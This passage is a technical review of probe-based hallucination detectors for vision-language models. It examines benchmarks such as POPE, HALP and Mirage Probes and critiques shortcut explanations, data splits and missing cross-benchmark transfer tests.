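### What a detector can learn from yes/no questions

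High detector scores on POPE are easier to achieve than they look. In these tests, researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" after each question instead of letting the VLM answer, and the detector must identify the false one. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 86.4% of POPE's questions correctly on its own. A detector that flagged every inserted answer that differed from the model's would therefore have an AUROC of 0.864 without detecting any of the model's own mistakes.

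Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, provide the numbers to show how little this skill helps with free text. One of their baselines is the probability that the VLM assigns to the token under test. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it did almost as well as the trained detectors on yes/no questions and no better than chance on free text:

| Detector, trained separately for each benchmark | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO-Caption |
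|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (no training) | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| RepProbing | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.763 | 0.884 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.826 | 0.910 |
| Role-Break | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.852 | 0.929 |

VIB-Probe's scores differ considerably between the two papers, for example 0.752 and 0.910 on COCO-Caption. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues judged whole sentences there, while Wang and colleagues judged individual object nouns. A detector's scores on benchmarks with the same name are therefore not always comparable.

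The Role-Break detector measures how each attention head divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own reply. It compares this division with the head's average on faithful tokens, and a logistic regression combines the deviations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the regression has 3,073 parameters, compared with about 135 million for VIB-Probe. Its performance depends mostly on keeping the heads separate. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered the AUROC on LLaVA's captions from about 0.93 to 0.82, while leaving out the comparison with faithful tokens made almost no difference.

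A detector could also take a shortcut by recognising only the inserted word. If 80% of a benchmark's questions had the answer "yes", every inserted "No" would have an 80% chance of being false, and such a detector would have an AUROC of 0.80. Wang and colleagues tested this on POPE with a classifier given only the inserted word. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500 for all six VLMs, because half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes". When they trained and tested detectors separately on inserted "Yes" answers and inserted "No" answers, the AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.978, at least as high as with both words together. The answer word therefore doesn't explain the detector's success on POPE, although it could on a less balanced benchmark.

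The single-word tests leave another explanation open. Among inserted "Yes" answers, the false ones are exactly those about absent objects, so a detector could succeed simply by reading whether the VLM sees the object. Among inserted "No" answers, the false ones are about objects that are present. Training a detector on one word and testing it on the other would separate the possibilities:

| What the detector reads | AUROC when trained on "Yes" and tested on "No" |
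|---|---|
| Whether the answer fits the picture | High |
| Whether the object is present | Close to 0, because the meaning of the signal reverses |

The detector trained on both words gives some evidence for the first possibility. Neither the word alone, the object's presence alone, nor a weighted sum of the two predicts the label. So a linear detector can reach the reported 0.906 to 0.974 only if the attention patterns already reflect whether the word matches the picture.

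Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each benchmark and did not test any of them on another benchmark. One of their results suggests that transfer could go badly. When the model hallucinated, the heads' attention to the image changed in opposite directions on POPE and in captions. A probe trained on POPE to treat low attention to the image as a sign of hallucination would flag the wrong words in a caption. The full detector combines many heads and all four sources of attention, so it might also use signals that change in the same direction on both tasks.

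### A random split of mixed questions

*HALP* covers a much wider range of questions but holds out none of the types. It draws 10,000 questions from six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 3,926 | Objects, attributes and relations |
| HaloQuest | 2,784 | Trick questions |
| POPE | 1,230 | Presence of objects |
| MME | 885 | Mixed perception and reasoning |
| HallusionBench | 617 | Visual illusions |
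| MathVista | 558 | Mathematics |

GPT-4 judged whether each VLM's answer contained a hallucination, and it matched the human consensus on 97% of a sample of 200. The probes are multilayer networks that each use one type of input, taken before the VLM generates any text. Their average AUROC across eight VLMs was 0.694 using the average output of the vision encoder, 0.685 using the state at the last image token, and 0.873 using the state at the last token of the question.

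The split put 80% of the questions in the training set and 20% in the validation set, with the same proportions of hallucination types in each. The probe was therefore trained on every type in the validation set. It may also have been trained on the same images. AMBER's yes/no questions cover only 1,004 images, so 3,926 questions average at least 3.9 per image, and a random split would usually put questions about the same image in both sets.

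These scores show that hidden states contain information about upcoming hallucinations on familiar mixtures of questions, but not how much of that information is specific to those mixtures. The average AUROC for the last question token is 0.873, which is higher than the average in any of the eight domains into which *HALP* sorts the questions. The highest domain average is 0.863, for attribute recognition. A pooled score above every domain's score suggests that the probes score well partly by telling risky domains from safe ones, as in the counting and chart example.

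The results from early layers raise a similar doubt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.861 at the earliest layer, compared with 0.915 at the last. The model has done very little processing by the earliest layer, so the probe may be using the wording of the question, which differs between benchmarks. This does not hold for every VLM, since the earliest layer of LLaVA-Next gave an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. A classifier trained on the question text alone would show how much the wording can predict.

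Scores also vary between domains when all of them are in the training set. The probes reached 0.855 on reading text in images, 0.694 on questions about identities and general knowledge, and 0.456 on video and the order of events. The last figure is very uncertain because the collection has only 170 such questions. About 34 would be in the validation set, which gives each VLM's AUROC a standard error of about 0.1. Scores by type of hallucination are harder to use because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which type, object or attribute, has 3,493 questions and which has 1,622.

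The same data could be used to test transfer properly. Because the domains are already labeled, a researcher could train a probe on seven of them, test it on the eighth, and compare the result with the score from the random split.

### Detecting answers that ignore the image

*Mirage Probes* examines answers that a VLM could have given without looking. A rule labels each answer by comparing it with the VLM's reply to the same question without the image:

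- Mirage: both replies give the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts.
- Not a mirage: without the image, the model says that it is uncertain or cannot answer.
- Ambiguous: the model answers confidently without the image, but the two replies differ. The probes do not use these examples.

The label can be wrong, since a model may use the image and still reach the answer it would have given without it. The researchers also tried two other labelling rules but rejected them because the probes became much less accurate, so the chosen rule may favour labels that are easy to predict.

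To stop a probe from predicting the label by recognising the topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. When one wording produced a mirage and another didn't, they put one reply of each kind in the training set. The two replies concern the same image and almost the same question, so the probe can't use the topic to tell them apart.

The main results are for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5. The benchmarks are VQA-RAD, which asks about radiology images, MMMU-Pro, and MedXpertQA, which has difficult medical questions. The probes read hidden states from a pass over the whole conversation, including the reply. The text baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier that sees only which words and word pairs the reply contains. All of these classifiers trained on the paraphrase pairs. The table gives their accuracy, where guessing would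 score 50%:

| VLM | What the classifier reads | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Hidden state with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen | Words of the reply | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen | Difference between states with and without the image | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Ovis | Hidden state with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
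| Ovis | Words of the reply | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Ovis | Difference between states with and without the image | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

On VQA-RAD, probes on Qwen's hidden states clearly beat the text baseline, by 13 points. On MMMU-Pro they lead by only 3 points, which is weak evidence when each test set has at most 100 examples. The Ovis results on MedXpertQA are even weaker evidence, because only 18 training examples were available. In that test, a probe on another part of the network scored 63.3%, below the text baseline's 66.7%, although the paper claims that its linear probes beat the baseline everywhere.

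The difference probes score much higher because their task is easier. Their input is the model's activations on an example with the image minus its activations on the same example without it, and the label comes from comparing the same two runs. If the model refuses to answer without the image, the two replies are very different, and the activations probably are too. If it gives nearly the same reply both times, the activations should be closer. A difference probe can therefore largely reconstruct the labelling rule.

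A difference probe also requires a second run of the VLM for every question, whereas BICR's blank-image loss requires the extra run only during training. Anyone who has already generated both replies could apply the labelling rule directly, without a probe. The difference probes show that removing the image affects mirages and other answers differently. Only the first row for each VLM tests whether the state with the image is enough to detect that the model ignored the picture.

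### Word cues that fail on a new benchmark

None of the activation probes in *Mirage Probes* trained on one benchmark and was tested on another. The text baseline did, and its results are a good illustration of what such a test can expose. When the researchers trained on ordinary examples instead of paraphrase pairs, the words of Qwen's replies predicted the label with 77% to 82% accuracy within each benchmark. A linear probe on the hidden states managed only 61% to 65%. But when the text classifier trained on one benchmark and faced another, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 57%:

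| Trained on | Tested on VQA-RAD | Tested on MMMU-Pro | Tested on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 77.1% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | 48.7% | 81.5% | 51.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 49.7% | 56.9% | 79.6% |

Wording cues were strong but specific to each benchmark, so testing on another benchmark removes their advantage without the need for paraphrases. The hidden-state probes scored lower on familiar data but might have transferred better. The same table for these probes would be the most useful addition to the study.

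### One mechanism or two?

The authors suggest that the probes do best on VQA-RAD because mirages have two causes. In a "spurious image" mirage, the VLM forms a false internal picture and answers from it. In a "textual bias" mirage, it answers from the wording of the question and general knowledge. They think VQA-RAD mostly produces the first kind, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture, so a single probe for one of those benchmarks has to find two different directions.

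They support this with two measurements. GPT-5-mini judged whether a person would need the image to answer. Among questions that led to mirages, it said yes for 98% in VQA-RAD, 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. The other measurement is the Prior Harnessing Index,

PHI = ln p(correct answer given the question) − ln p(correct answer given only "What is the answer?"),

which they calculate without the image. For Ovis, the mean was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which corresponds to making the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. It was 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. But MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice, and a question that lists its options can make the correct one more probable simply by mentioning it. The index may therefore partly measure answer format.

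The paper also reports that a probe trained on VQA-RAD alone often scores higher than one trained on all three benchmarks (72.0% versus 61.2% for Qwen). But the second probe is also tested on harder questions. Qwen's three single-benchmark scores average 62.3%, so training on the mixture lowered its score by about one point. For Ovis, the probe trained on the mixture scored 72.2%, above the single-benchmark average of 69.3%. Neither result suggests that two directions interfered with each other.

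One small transfer test bears on the hypothesis more directly. Using Qwen's activations on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the researchers trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and on questions that didn't:

| Training questions | Tested on questions that don't need the image | Tested on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't need the image | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Need the image | 58.2% | 58.0% |

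If the two groups had different mechanisms, each probe should do worse on the other group, but neither did. The paper's explanation is that what a person needs from an image may differ from what a VLM needs. All four scores are also close to chance, so there was little accuracy to lose.

A stronger test would divide the questions within each benchmark by the likely mechanism, for instance using an index that corrects for listed options. The hypothesis and a simpler explanation based on benchmark differences then make opposite predictions:

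| Test questions | If the mechanism matters | If the benchmark matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, different benchmark | Good transfer | Poor transfer |
| Different mechanism, same benchmark | Poor transfer | Good transfer |

Poor transfer from VQA-RAD to MMMU-Pro would not be enough evidence, because those benchmarks also differ in subject, images and answer format. Even the predicted pattern would show only that the signals differ. To show that one kind of mirage depends on a false internal picture, researchers would have to intervene on the activations, as the paper acknowledges.

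### Conflicts during long reasoning

A VLM that reasons at length can also rely on the wrong source when its sources disagree. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, distinguish three kinds of conflict. Vision conflicts with prior knowledge when a picture shows a blue banana, vision conflicts with text when the prompt calls that banana green, and prior knowledge conflicts with text when the prompt calls Paris the capital of Italy.

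The dataset contains more than 7,500 reasoning traces from three VLMs. An automated process based on a language model marked the passages where a conflict was active. A probe then classified each token's hidden state as "no conflict" or one of the three kinds of conflict, with a one-vs-rest AUROC of 0.932 to 0.988.

The probe had high AUROCs but low precision. It wrongly flagged 11.3% of tokens without a conflict and missed 46.6% of those with one. In the Llama-based model's reasoning, 5.6% of tokens were in conflict, so at these error rates about 78% of flagged tokens would be false alarms. Conflicts between vision and prior knowledge were the hardest to detect, with 67.1% of those tokens missed.

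When Tang and colleagues combined the predictions across each full reasoning trace, they identified every conflict between prior knowledge and text in two of the VLMs. This result has a similar weakness to the perfect score for reasoning modes in Qwen3-14B. Each example contains only one kind of conflict, so anything else that distinguishes the three sets of examples also predicts the label. For example, the Llama-based model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens for conflicts between vision and text, 327 for those between vision and prior knowledge, and 239 for those between prior knowledge and text. A probe could be detecting signs of such differences instead of the conflicts themselves.

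This objection applies less to detecting whether any conflict is active, because tokens with and without a conflict occur in the same piece of reasoning. The four-class probe was trained on all three kinds of conflict, but a two-class probe could be trained on two kinds and tested on reasoning that involves the held-out third. Success would suggest that the VLM has a general internal signal for disagreement between its sources, since the probe's training data would have included no examples of the third kind.
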